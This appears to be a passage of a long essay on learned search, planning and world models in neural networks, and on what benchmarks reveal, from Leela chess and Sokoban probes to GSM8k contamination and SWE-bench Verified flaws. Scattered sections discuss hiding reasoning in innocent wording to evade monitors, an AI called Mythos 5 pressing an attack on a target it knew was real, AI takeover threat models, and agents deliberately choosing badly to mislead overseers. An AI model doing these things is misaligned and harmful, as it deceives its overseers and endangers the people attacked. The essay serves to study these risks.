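When Hubinger and colleagues wrote, it was largely theoretical that a network might learn to search by itself. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs of learned search in Leela. They set aside its hand-written search and studied only the policy network, which chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers.

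The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't. In one, White sacrifices a knight, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate. They wanted to know whether the network represents the rook's move while it is still choosing the knight's.

Leela's network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, which made three tests possible:

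- The researchers replaced the activations for one square with those from a slightly altered position. When they did this to the square where the third move would land, a 50% preference for the correct first move would typically have dropped to 13%. For the most influential of the squares not directly involved, it would have dropped only to about 37%.
- They removed a single link, out of about 1.5 million, that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this would have cut a 50% preference to 18% or less.
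- They trained a probe to read the third move from the activations. It was right 92% of the time, against 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

This is good evidence of look-ahead, at least in difficult positions. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play, which search would require. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How much it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

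But a network can find a good move and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would have played if it had stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which the network would have played the winning move if it had stopped at an earlier layer, but played a different move in the end. The look-ahead mechanism was working in these puzzles too. Most of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

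Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the look-ahead. When they altered the activations to counteract this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong.

A researcher who finds planning inside a model can't assume that the planning controls what the model does. But a model that never carries out a dangerous plan may still be able to find one, and a small change to the model might be enough to make it act on that plan.

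### Plans for boxes and rhymes

The fullest evidence of learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained to play the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of the game. They counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

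The researchers could use probes to read, from the activations for each square, whether the network would later push a box off that square and in which direction. These predictions formed routes that grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met. Sometimes the network began with a short, blocked route and then replaced it with a longer one. Its plans improved when the researchers made it wait five steps before moving.

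To test whether the plans guided the network's actions, they made 200 levels with a short path and a long one. They added the activation pattern for squares the player will never step on along the short path, and a pattern pointing down the long one. The network then solved the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they changed, compared with 28% to 34% for random patterns. Redirecting a box in the same way worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

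The network therefore appears to do all three parts of a search. The evidence that it evaluates its plans is the weakest, because it comes mostly from examples in which a better plan replaced a bad one. The network also handled some unusual levels, such as ones with extra boxes or ones where walls appeared during play.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly worked out how a network that plays Sokoban searches for routes. Small groups of weights extend a route from one square to the next. When a route hits an obstacle, a negative value spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another route take over. Each operation is local and about as simple as a rule of thumb, but together they carry out a search that can back out of dead ends.

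Language models can plan ahead too. In the study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers, Lindsey and colleagues also had it complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, the model represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings, and then wrote a line that ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green". The model was working toward one of its candidate endings, but it may not have compared them, since "rabbit" might have been the stronger association.

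### How hard search is to learn

Networks don't easily learn to search. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) gave small networks a start, a goal and a list of one-way connections between points, and trained them to name the next point on a path to the goal.

In randomly generated examples, the goal was usually only one or two steps away, and networks trained on these did badly when it was farther. A six-layer network became almost perfect when it was trained on examples that included distant goals as often as near ones and made shortcuts useless.

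For every point at once, the network kept track of which other points could be reached from it, rather than trying one path after another. Each layer combined these sets of reachable points. For example, if point 1 leads to point 3 and point 3 leads to point 5, a layer can add point 5 to the set for point 1. The distance covered can double with each layer, so six layers could in theory cover 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 steps. In practice, a network trained on goals up to 12 steps away handled goals 13 and 14 steps away but no farther.

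Training succeeded less often on larger maps, and larger networks did no better. Letting the networks write out intermediate steps made the task easier to learn, but large maps remained difficult.

These networks were tiny and learned only this task, so the results are weak evidence about today's largest models. Saparov and colleagues say much larger models or different training methods might succeed. But the experiments suggest that models tend to learn a shortcut first if the data contain one.

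### Search in written steps

A language model makes one pass through its layers for each token, and the number of layers limits how many steps it can take in a row during that pass. *Reasoning models* get around this limit by writing a long text before they answer. In the text they can try an approach, notice a mistake and go back. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that learned to correct itself in this way mainly through reinforcement learning.

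The text can then contain the three parts of a search. For example, a model might write down four ways to fix a program, work out what each would break, and choose one. Millidge had already described such written reasoning as a very basic form of direct optimization, and distinguished search within one pass from search spread over several passes.

Search that a model writes out is easier to supervise because people, or other AI systems, can read it. But they can't rely on it completely. Claude's account of how it added two numbers did not match the method it used, and Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was attacking were simulated. Millidge points out that a model could also hide information in the wording of innocent-looking text.

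Later passes can read activations from earlier ones as well as the text, but this doesn't permit hidden reasoning of unlimited length. In an ordinary language model, a layer can use only what lower layers have computed, whether in the current pass or an earlier one. A model with 100 layers can therefore do at most 100 layers of work in a row before the result has to go through a written token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token carries at most 16 bits. A long plan would have to leave traces in the text, though a reader might not recognize them.

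### Safe because they don't search?

If language models do little searching of their own, their good behavior may be poor evidence about systems that do more. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (Ruthenis, 2023) argued this about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The classic fears concern systems that, like humans, model the world and look for actions that achieve their goals. Ruthenis agreed with optimists that the language models of the time did not secretly plot in this way, and thought developers could make them a thousand times larger without danger, but believed the same limitation would keep them from making great scientific discoveries.

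On this argument, when developers remove what limits the models' abilities, they also remove what makes them safe. Ruthenis imagines a developer who correctly concludes that current models are safe and then makes a small change to the design. The change makes the models far more capable and able to scheme, but the developer still believes they are safe.

The replies mostly disputed the link between the two limits. One commenter wrote that AI no smarter than humans could still transform the world if it was cheap and ran a hundred times faster. They also thought an AI agent might be powerful even if it could do no serious planning within a single pass, because it could plan in writing, where people could monitor it. They gave this about a 15% chance of holding for AI that could automate research and development. Another commenter thought the chance was much higher, because written reasoning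 adds so much ability. A third agreed that faithful written reasoning would make AI much easier to control, but warned that developers were not on track to achieve it.

Ruthenis conceded that the title might have overstated the case, but still argued that later models needn't share the limits of current ones. Language models have since become far more capable than Ruthenis expected in the post. This doesn't refute the warning, because the post's reassurance covered only models trained as they were in 2023, and developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. But much of the added ability came from written reasoning, as the replies had suggested it could, and not from the hidden plotting that Ruthenis feared.

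A more optimistic theory treats a language model as a huge store of shallow circuits, each of which carries out only a few steps. No single circuit would be complex enough to scheme, so developers could make the model safe by finding the harmful circuits and weakening them one by one. The theory would explain why misbehaving models often seem to try one trick after another instead of following a long plan.

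The weakness of this theory is that harmless circuits can combine into something harmful. A circuit that finds passwords in a file and another that logs in to a server are both useful in ordinary work, but together they can let a model break into a computer. A model with a million circuits has a trillion ordered pairs, and a long stretch of written reasoning may combine thousands of circuits. Developers could check every circuit individually and still miss a dangerous combination.

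*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* accepts this, although it too describes networks as collections of simple learned rules. It argues that such rules can implement search and planning, and that any high-level behavior could emerge from them. It also says that some versions of the theory can't be refuted, because enough simple rules can reproduce any computation. It quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who expected the rules in more powerful systems to become more general but never divide neatly into an objective, a world model and a search. If Shah is right, researchers who look for a separate objective inside a dangerous model may not find one.

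### Can rules of thumb be relentless?

The town is a small test of whether rules of thumb can pursue a goal as persistently as search. With one stretch of street closed, the driver with a compass got stuck on 50 of the 9,900 trips. Under one added rule, the driver goes one junction north or south when no open street leads nearer to the destination, then carries on. The driver now completes every trip by the shortest open route, as the search system does with a corrected map.

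If the matching stretch of the next street to the north is also closed, a driver who always tries north first goes up one junction and finds the way blocked. The rule of thumb then leads back south, because that is nearer to the destination, and the driver keeps trying, going back and forth forever. The search system needs only a second correction to its map to reach the destination.

The driver could get a third rule for this case, but the main disagreement is about how far adding rules can work. Imagine a plan with 10 stages and one of 10 possible problems at each stage. If the right response depends only on the stage and the current problem, 10 × 10 = 100 rules are enough. If it depends on the whole combination of problems, the rules must cover 10<sup>10</sup>, or 10 billion, cases. For longer plans of this second kind, there are soon too many cases to store, which is the same limit that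 rules out Blockhead's table.

The strongest reason to think that dangerous goal pursuit needs search is that an AI trying to take control from people would face opponents who noticed and changed their defenses. Each change would alter which of the AI's next moves could work. Chess is similar, in that a sacrifice is good only because of what follows it. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network, which plays without explicit search, did not match Stockfish even after training on 15.3 billion of Stockfish's estimates, and it sometimes failed to finish games it had nearly won.

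But a model that relies on rules of thumb can be dangerous without matching the best searcher. The same network beat strong human players, and a computer attack on a poorly defended hospital may need only familiar steps in a familiar order. The rules can also be much more general than "go north if stuck". If a model has learned to read error messages, question its first idea and try something else, it can apply those rules to problems nobody listed in advance.

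Persistence can also come from outside the network. Software that runs an AI agent typically calls the model again and again, each time with the task and a record of earlier steps, so even a model that only reacts to its current input can keep pursuing the task. Ruoss and colleagues' player lacked such a record, which is partly why it drifted between winning plans. Mythos 5 had a summary of its earlier work and kept attacking even when the summary included the fact that its target was real, though we can't tell from this whether it was searching internally.

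So serious harm doesn't require search inside the network, but defeating opponents who keep adapting probably requires search somewhere. That search might happen within a single pass, in written reasoning, or in a program that asks a model for ten plans and runs the one that scores best. The location matters for oversight because operators can read and change a scoring criterion written as a line of text in the program, but they would first have to find one that is in the network's weights. Shah's prediction implies that there may be no single place to look.

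## What understanding adds to correct answers

A search compares options by predicting what each would lead to, and the mechanism that makes these predictions can also serve goals that nobody gave the system in training. The town's fourth system gave the same directions as the others, but it could also work out how to cut off the hospital. Evaluators therefore have a reason to ask whether a model understands a subject or only answers questions about it correctly, as long as "understands" is defined in a way they can test. Block admitted that he couldn't say much about the "richness" his string-searcher lacked. Others have since proposed definitions, but many trained networks meet them only in part.

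### Many answers from a short description

Someone who understands addition doesn't have to remember every sum. The score in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, which came out near zero for Blockhead, builds on this idea:

score = log<sub>2</sub>(*N*) / *C*

*N* is the number of distinct outputs a system can give in response to different inputs, and *C* is the length in bits of its full description, including any stored data. Outputs count separately only if knowing one doesn't help to predict another. A table of 1,000 ten-bit entries takes 10,000 bits to describe. Dividing log<sub>2</sub>(1,000), which is about 10, by 10,000 gives the table a score of about 0.001.

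The score's value matters less than how it changes as the problems get bigger. By this definition, a system "knows" a domain if its description stays the same size while the number of outputs it can produce grows without limit. The table below applies this to adding two binary numbers. It assumes, for illustration, that an adding circuit takes 20 bits to describe for each digit it handles, and that a general procedure for carrying takes 2,000 bits.

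| System | 8-digit numbers | 64-digit numbers | 1,000-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of all sums | 0.00003 | 6 × 10<sup>−39</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−602</sup> |
| Circuit built for that length | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Carrying procedure | 0.008 | 0.064 | 1 |

The circuit beats the procedure on short numbers, but engineers have to build a bigger circuit for longer ones. It therefore computes sums without "knowing" addition. All three systems give the same answers to 8-digit problems, so a test limited to those problems couldn't distinguish them.

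The measure is inconsistent in what it counts. For a logic gate, it counts the two possible outputs, although there are four possible inputs. For the adding circuit, it counts every pair of inputs, although many pairs have the same sum. The formula also doesn't check whether the outputs are correct, which the paper covers with a separate condition.

A more serious problem is that, in the town example, this definition ranks the rule of thumb above the search system. The rule of thumb works on an open grid of any size without getting longer, so it counts as "knowing" how to give directions. The search system has to store a map, which grows with the town. If each road takes 14 bits and the search program takes 1,000, the search system scores about 0.004, while a 1,000-bit rule of thumb scores 0.013. The search system's score falls toward zero in larger towns, as a table's does. Yet it gets around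 a closed street once somebody corrects its map, while the rule of thumb can leave a driver stuck.

A defender could answer that the score always applies to a particular domain, and that the rule of thumb does badly in the domain of towns with closed streets. But evaluators would have to think of closed streets before they could choose that domain, and they worry most about situations nobody has thought of. The score is also insensitive to what happens inside a neural network, because *C* is the total size of the weights. When the network that learned clock arithmetic replaced its stored sums with an algorithm, *C* stayed the same and the score would have risen by only about 15%.

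### Representations and tables

Yetman asks what happens inside. He wants to know whether language models work from representations, as people and animals are thought to, or only from memorized text and "stochastic table look-up". He gives four conditions that together make an internal state a representation of something, and he illustrates them with a paper map of Toronto:

1. The state carries information about the thing, as the map does about the streets.
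2. The system can use the state for that information. A map that someone could use only to soak up spilled milk would fail this condition.
3. Using the information makes robust behavior possible, meaning behavior that survives small changes in circumstances.
4. The state is part of the mechanism that produces the behavior. The map also carries information about the printer's ink, but a walker's route doesn't depend on the ink, so the map doesn't represent it.

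Yetman argues that language models meet these conditions in at least some cases, so table look-up can't be the whole explanation. He doesn't require the behavior to succeed. Someone who always holds their map the wrong way around will get lost, but they still have a map. Likewise, a model that fails a test may have a good representation but misuse it.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat understanding as a grasp of connections and divide it into three levels:

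- **Conceptual understanding** connects the many forms in which one thing can appear. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet had an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which became active for descriptions in different languages and for pictures. When researchers turned this feature up to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.
- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
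- **Principled understanding** replaces a collection of facts with a compact rule that connects them, as the clock-arithmetic network did.

Beckmann and Queloz grade mechanisms instead of whole models. The same model can have mechanisms at all three levels and still answer many questions from memorized text or shallow rules of thumb, so they recommend asking which mechanisms carry out a given task. This fits the evidence from arithmetic, where a model used a table and a rough estimate in parallel. But this approach doesn't give an evaluator a general verdict on a model, since a model that has a concept may not use it when it matters.

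### A board that nobody described

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a well-known test case, the network Othello-GPT. Its makers trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. They then trained probes to predict from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, or about one square per board.

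When researchers edited the activations that represented a square, the network's next moves changed to match the edited board, so the network was using the board representation that the probes had found.

Later work found that the network computes this board with many local rules rather than one compact procedure. One rule might determine the color of a single square after a particular pattern of moves. Othello-GPT therefore does well if understanding means having and using a representation, and less well if it means having a short procedure that covers every case. The difference could matter in an unusual game, where a network with a usable representation of the board can still get a square wrong because no rule fits.

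What a network learns also depends on its training games. Vafa and colleagues compared an Othello network trained on championship games with one trained on artificially generated games. Both scored similarly on standard tests. When the researchers forced unexpected moves on them, the network trained on artificial games still played almost perfectly, while the other failed immediately.

### What the taxi tests measured

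Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect Four to explain why standard tests can miss such differences. Players drop disks into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board.

The *compression* test covers more of the route ahead. Suppose two taxi routes lead to the same junction and have the same final destination. Any continuation that is legal after one route is then legal after the other, so a model that tracks its location correctly should accept the same continuations for both. A perfect score is 1. The Manhattan model trained on random walks scored 0.50, and the one trained on shortest routes scored 0.10.

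Beckmann and colleagues examined the random-walk model's activations on 146 pairs of routes from this test. They could read the correct junction from the activations after both routes in every pair, even though the model failed the test on 94 of the pairs. The errors arose later, during long continuations. When the researchers moved the destination farther away but kept the two routes the same, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the model still located itself correctly at the start in 99.8% of cases. The test was meant to detect a bad map, but it also partly measured how difficult the rest of the trip was.

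The detour tests also need careful interpretation. The researchers replaced some of the models' turns with other legal ones, without closing any streets. A 1% chance of a random detour at each turn reduced the shortest-route model's valid routes from 99% to 69%, and the figure was 66% when each detour was instead the turn it rated least likely. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 74% of the time when 75% of turns were random detours, and 51% of the time when the detours were the turns it rated least likely. Beckmann and colleagues found that single detours did not especially disrupt the random-walk model's ability to track its position. Repeated detours kept moving it away from its destination, leading to the kind of long route on which it tends to lose track of its position.

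They also found a reason correct answers can hide such lapses. The model stores junctions with the same legal moves in similar ways. If it briefly mistakes one junction for another, the two often allow the same moves, so its next move is still legal and doesn't reveal the mistake. It can then use its record of recent positions to recover.

A model can therefore have a map without using it well. When Beckmann and colleagues switched off the model's internal compass, it still made legal moves but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. A narrower model, with 384 numbers in each activation list instead of 1,600, had a map of about the same quality but completed 78% of the hardest detour tests, compared with 63% for the wider one.

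Training can improve a model's internal map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) introduced a method that trains a model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. When Beckmann and colleagues read the effect of a move at an unfamiliar junction from the internal state of a taxi model trained this way, they were correct 95% of the time, compared with 82% for a model of the same size trained only to predict the next token.

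These results weaken another of Vafa and colleagues' findings. GPT-4 solved all their logic puzzles about how three people are seated but scored only 0.21 on the compression test, so they concluded that it lacked a coherent world model. Given the taxi result, GPT-4 may instead have had a usable model of the seats and applied it unreliably. The score doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

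A model can also predict very well without learning the underlying principle. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues reported that a model that had learned to predict orbits did not recover the Newtonian force behind them. Kepler described the planets' elliptical paths in 1609, decades before Newton published his law of gravitation in 1687. Someone who knows only the ellipses can predict where Mars will be next year, but Newton's law also covers falling apples and the tides. By Beckmann and Queloz's standards, the orbit model may have had state-of-the-world understanding without principled understanding.

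### Correct definitions, wrong examples

People usually accept a good definition as evidence that someone understands a concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this evidence is reliable because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will give a wrong definition and write wrong haikus. Exam writers rely on such patterns to choose a few questions that only someone who understands the concept can answer. The same questions are a valid test of a language model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people.

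The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked them to recognize, produce and edit examples of the concepts. When a model defines a concept correctly but misapplies it, the researchers call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages said to have impressed Catherine the Great.

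| Task, after a correct definition | Reported potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing examples | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Producing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is double the share of wrong answers because Mancoridis and colleagues scaled it so that random guessing would score 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this makes the number look worse than it is. The post then halves all three rates, although the paper scaled only the first. It also points out that students memorize definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human comparison group. Without one, we don't know how unusual these error rates are. The post still accepts the results as some evidence that the models generalized badly.

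Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer the point about memorized definitions. They also looked at cases in which a model had defined a concept and then recognized several examples correctly, and found that it did only modestly better on further examples. But this finding doesn't replace a comparison with humans.

In some of the failures, the model may have understood the concept but failed to use it. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognized that they didn't rhyme. Similarly, the chess network found winning moves and then played others.

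The researchers also tested consistency by having models write examples of a concept and then judge them in a separate conversation. GPT-4o's judgments conflicted with its own examples in 32% of cases, compared with 1.5% for the reasoning model o3-mini. In a broader test, models wrote related questions, answered them and graded the answers. But on this test o3-mini was less consistent than GPT-4o, with 33% disagreement against 23%.

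All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a retest on 2026 models. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often current models misapply concepts. The argument about exams doesn't depend on the rates, though, because an evaluator still needs a reason to think that a model's mistakes follow human patterns.

### Recovering a map from choices alone

Even if nobody looks inside a system, its behavior can sometimes show that it must contain a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem to this effect. They define a world model as a list of probabilities that gives, for every state and every action, how likely each next state is. The theorem makes these assumptions:

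- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the complete state of the environment and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- For every goal up to a certain length, the agent's chance of success is at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance. A goal can be a sequence, such as cleaning the kitchen and then returning to the charger, or a choice between sequences.

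They assume nothing about how the agent works inside. To see how its choices reveal the world model, imagine a robot in a workshop with an unreliable machine. Pressing the button starts the machine 30% of the time. An investigator doesn't know this figure and can only give the robot goals and watch what it does:

1. The investigator offers the robot two ways to succeed. It can turn left and then press the button ten times, in which case it succeeds if the machine starts at most *r* times. Or it can turn right and press the button ten times, in which case it succeeds if the machine starts more than *r* times.
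2. The investigator notes which way the robot turns. If it is competent, it chooses the option that is more likely to succeed.
3. The investigator repeats this for each value of *r* from 0 to 10 and looks for the point at which the robot's choice changes. The machine has a 38% chance of starting at most twice and a 65% chance of starting at most three times. The robot therefore turns right when *r* is 2 and left when *r* is 3.
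4. The change at three starts out of ten tells the investigator that the probability is about 30%.
5. The investigator does the same for every other state, action and next state, and ends up with a complete world model.

This example has a perfect robot. A less competent one may switch at a slightly different point, which makes the estimate less precise. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is never more than

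√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

where *p* is the true probability, *n* is the greatest number of steps in a goal, and *δ* is how far the agent may fall short of the best possible success rate. Suppose *p* is 0.3 and the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, so *δ* is 0.5. If it manages this for goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most 0.09. For goals of up to 10,001 steps, it is at most 0.009. Even a mediocre agent must therefore encode an accurate world model if it can handle long enough goals.

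Real agents don't meet the third assumption, because they fail completely at some goals. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on such agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random. An investigator can still recover the world model from an agent that chooses partly at random, because an agent that often chose the worse option wouldn't be competent. Suppose two options have an 80% and a 20% chance of success, and the agent may fall at most 10% short of the best possible result. It then has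 to choose the better option at least 87% of the time, so an investigator can identify that option by repeating the question. Cifuentes also shows that competence at a smaller set of goals is enough.

### A world model in a table

The theorem depends only on an agent's choices, so it also covers a lookup table. Of the 9,900 routes in the town's table, 360 are a single move, and together they list all 180 roads in both directions. Anyone with the table could therefore draw the town's map. All four systems give these same routes, so in this sense all four encode the map. That includes the driver with a compass, who can't see which streets are open until reaching them.

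But drivers who follow the table still run into a barrier. Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem shows that an agent's choices encode a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. It therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the taxi experiments, in which researchers changed the model's internal representation of its position and its next move changed to match.

The theorem covers new goals in an unchanging world. Richens and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an agent that can adapt to enough changes in its environment must also have learned what causes what, and they argue that this takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals does. The town's table is enough to plan a new delivery round, but it doesn't show that a burst pipe on one street will flood the next.

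The theorem doesn't cover short-term competence. Suppose an agent only ever has to make a lamp light up on its next move, and always pulls lever A instead of lever B. Lever A might work 90% of the time and B 20%, or A might work 2% of the time and B 1%. A is the better choice in both cases, so the agent doesn't need to know the probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes put no useful limits on any of these probabilities. Goals with several steps are different because the agent has to weigh how likely whole sequences are.

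An agent can be competent at a narrow task without understanding much beyond it, just as a bus driver who knows one route perfectly may know nothing about the streets on either side. Even a broadly competent agent can be badly wrong about rare events, because they hardly affect its success rate. An agent that treats a one-in-a-million accident as impossible may do almost as well on every goal as one that knows the true risk.

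An important consequence for AI risk is that harmless training can supply knowledge useful for harmful goals. An agent that learned the workshop's probabilities to clean and repair things has also encoded what a saboteur would need to know about the same machines. Richens and colleagues suggest that such world models could explain why systems sometimes show abilities that nobody trained them for. Whether the agent can use the information for a new purpose depends on its mechanism, which the theorem does not cover.

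Richens and colleagues also see a benefit for safety, since overseers could extract an agent's world model from its choices and use it to check the agent's plans, even without access to its internals. The extracted model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable. But the method works only if the agent tries to achieve the goals it is given. If the robot in the workshop turned left when turning right was better, the investigator would get a wrong figure for the machine and might have no way of noticing.

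## What passing or failing a test shows about untested inputs

Anyone who infers an agent's world model from its choices has to assume that the agent would also choose competently in untested cases. Every evaluation depends on a similar inference from tested cases to untested ones. Statistics alone can justify part of that inference, whether the system looks its answers up or works them out, but the rest depends on the system's mechanism.

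### What a random sample guarantees

Suppose testers draw 10,000 requests at random from those that people send to a model, and the model handles all of them correctly. If it failed on 0.03% of requests, its chance of passing every test would be 0.9997<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that it fails on less than 0.03% of such requests. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately this limit. With one failure in 10,000 tests, the limit would be about 0.047%.

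The calculation would hold for Blockhead as well as for a person. But it assumes that the model stays the same after the test, that the questions are new to it, that they are a random sample of the requests it will get, and that the testers recognize failures.

A popular model might get 100 million requests a day, so a failure rate of 0.03% would mean 30,000 failures a day. That may be tolerable if a failure is a clumsy email, but not if it is help with a weapon. Testers would need about 300 million tests without a failure to bring the limit down to one failure a day, which is equal to three days of requests.

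### Questions the model has already seen

This guarantee doesn't hold if developers trained the model on the test questions. Training selects a rule that fits those questions from a huge number of possible rules, some of which will fit by luck. If 1,024 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, on average one of them gets all ten right, but that person is no more likely than anyone else to guess the eleventh correctly.

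How much luck can explain depends on how many rules there were to choose from, and so on how long the rule is:

1. A rule with a failure rate of *ε* fits *n* random examples with a probability of (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is at most *e*<sup>−*εn*</sup>.
2. There are at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> rules that someone could write down in *k* bits. The chance that any rule this bad fits all the examples is therefore at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> × *e*<sup>−*εn*</sup>.
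3. Set this chance equal to a small number *δ* and solve for *ε*. With confidence 1 − *δ*, a *k*-bit rule that fits all the examples has a failure rate of at most (*k* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) / *n*.

The table applies this to 10,000 examples, with 99% confidence.

| Length of the rule | Highest failure rate on new examples |
|---|---|
| 0 bits (someone fixed the rule before seeing the examples) | 0.05% |
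| 100 bits | 0.74% |
| 1,000 bits | 7.0% |
| 10,000 bits | 69% |
| 1,000,000 bits | No guarantee |

The first row is the earlier test with fresh questions, at 99% confidence instead of 95%. In the last row, a lookup table of a million bits has room for 100 bits about each of the 10,000 examples, so it can store the answers. Its perfect score on those examples is therefore no evidence about how it would do on any others. A 100-bit rule that gets all 10,000 right is too small to store the answers, so it must have captured a pattern that they share.

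The same perfect score can therefore support a prediction for one mechanism and not for another. But the evaluator can't tell from the score how long the rule is and has to find that out in some other way. A model without a guarantee won't necessarily fail. Language models take up far more than a million bits, and they still answer many new questions correctly.

### Contaminated benchmarks

Contamination puts evaluators in this position while they think their questions are new to the model. A *benchmark*, a standard set of questions for comparing models, is particularly at risk because people often publish and discuss its questions online.

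Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, measured the effect on GSM8k, a popular benchmark of school math problems. They had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, without using language models, and kept them unpublished.

The comparison is valid only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones, so the researchers checked this in several ways. People asked to pick out the new problem from a group of five succeeded 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Under a time limit, people solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones. Two language models that predate GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

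Some newer models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8k. Memorization could produce a gap of that size. For example, a model that could solve 60% of new problems and had memorized the answers to a fifth of GSM8k would score 20% + 0.6 × 80% = 68% on GSM8k. Models that were more likely to reproduce the text of GSM8k problems also tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that they had memorized part of the benchmark.

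But these models hadn't only memorized. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as a model 25 times its size. The leading models of the time did almost as well on the new problems as on the old ones. Zhang and colleagues think this is more likely because strong models learn to solve such problems, even if they have also seen the answers, than because their developers were more careful with the training data. Among Mistral's models, only the largest showed no gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that one alone.

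*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern with altered versions of GSM8k problems. One small model made logical errors 6% more often on the altered problems, while the difference for GPT-4o was about 1%. Two other small models made slightly fewer errors on the altered problems, so a gap of a few points isn't always a sign of memorization.

### A benchmark wrong in both directions

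SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems, went wrong in a more complicated way. Each problem comes from a bug report in an open-source project. The model gets the report and the code, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024, and it tracks this kind of programming ability under its Preparedness Framework, its procedure for managing severe risks.

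In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the decision. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some hidden tests accept only fixes that use a function name that the bug report never mentions. Others check for features that the report doesn't ask for.

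These 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that relied only on the reports could hardly score much above 84%. The best score had already reached 80.9%.

A model can pass a flawed test if it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that the project had added this setting around version 4.1. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. In some cases, all three could reproduce fixes or details of the problem descriptions word for word.

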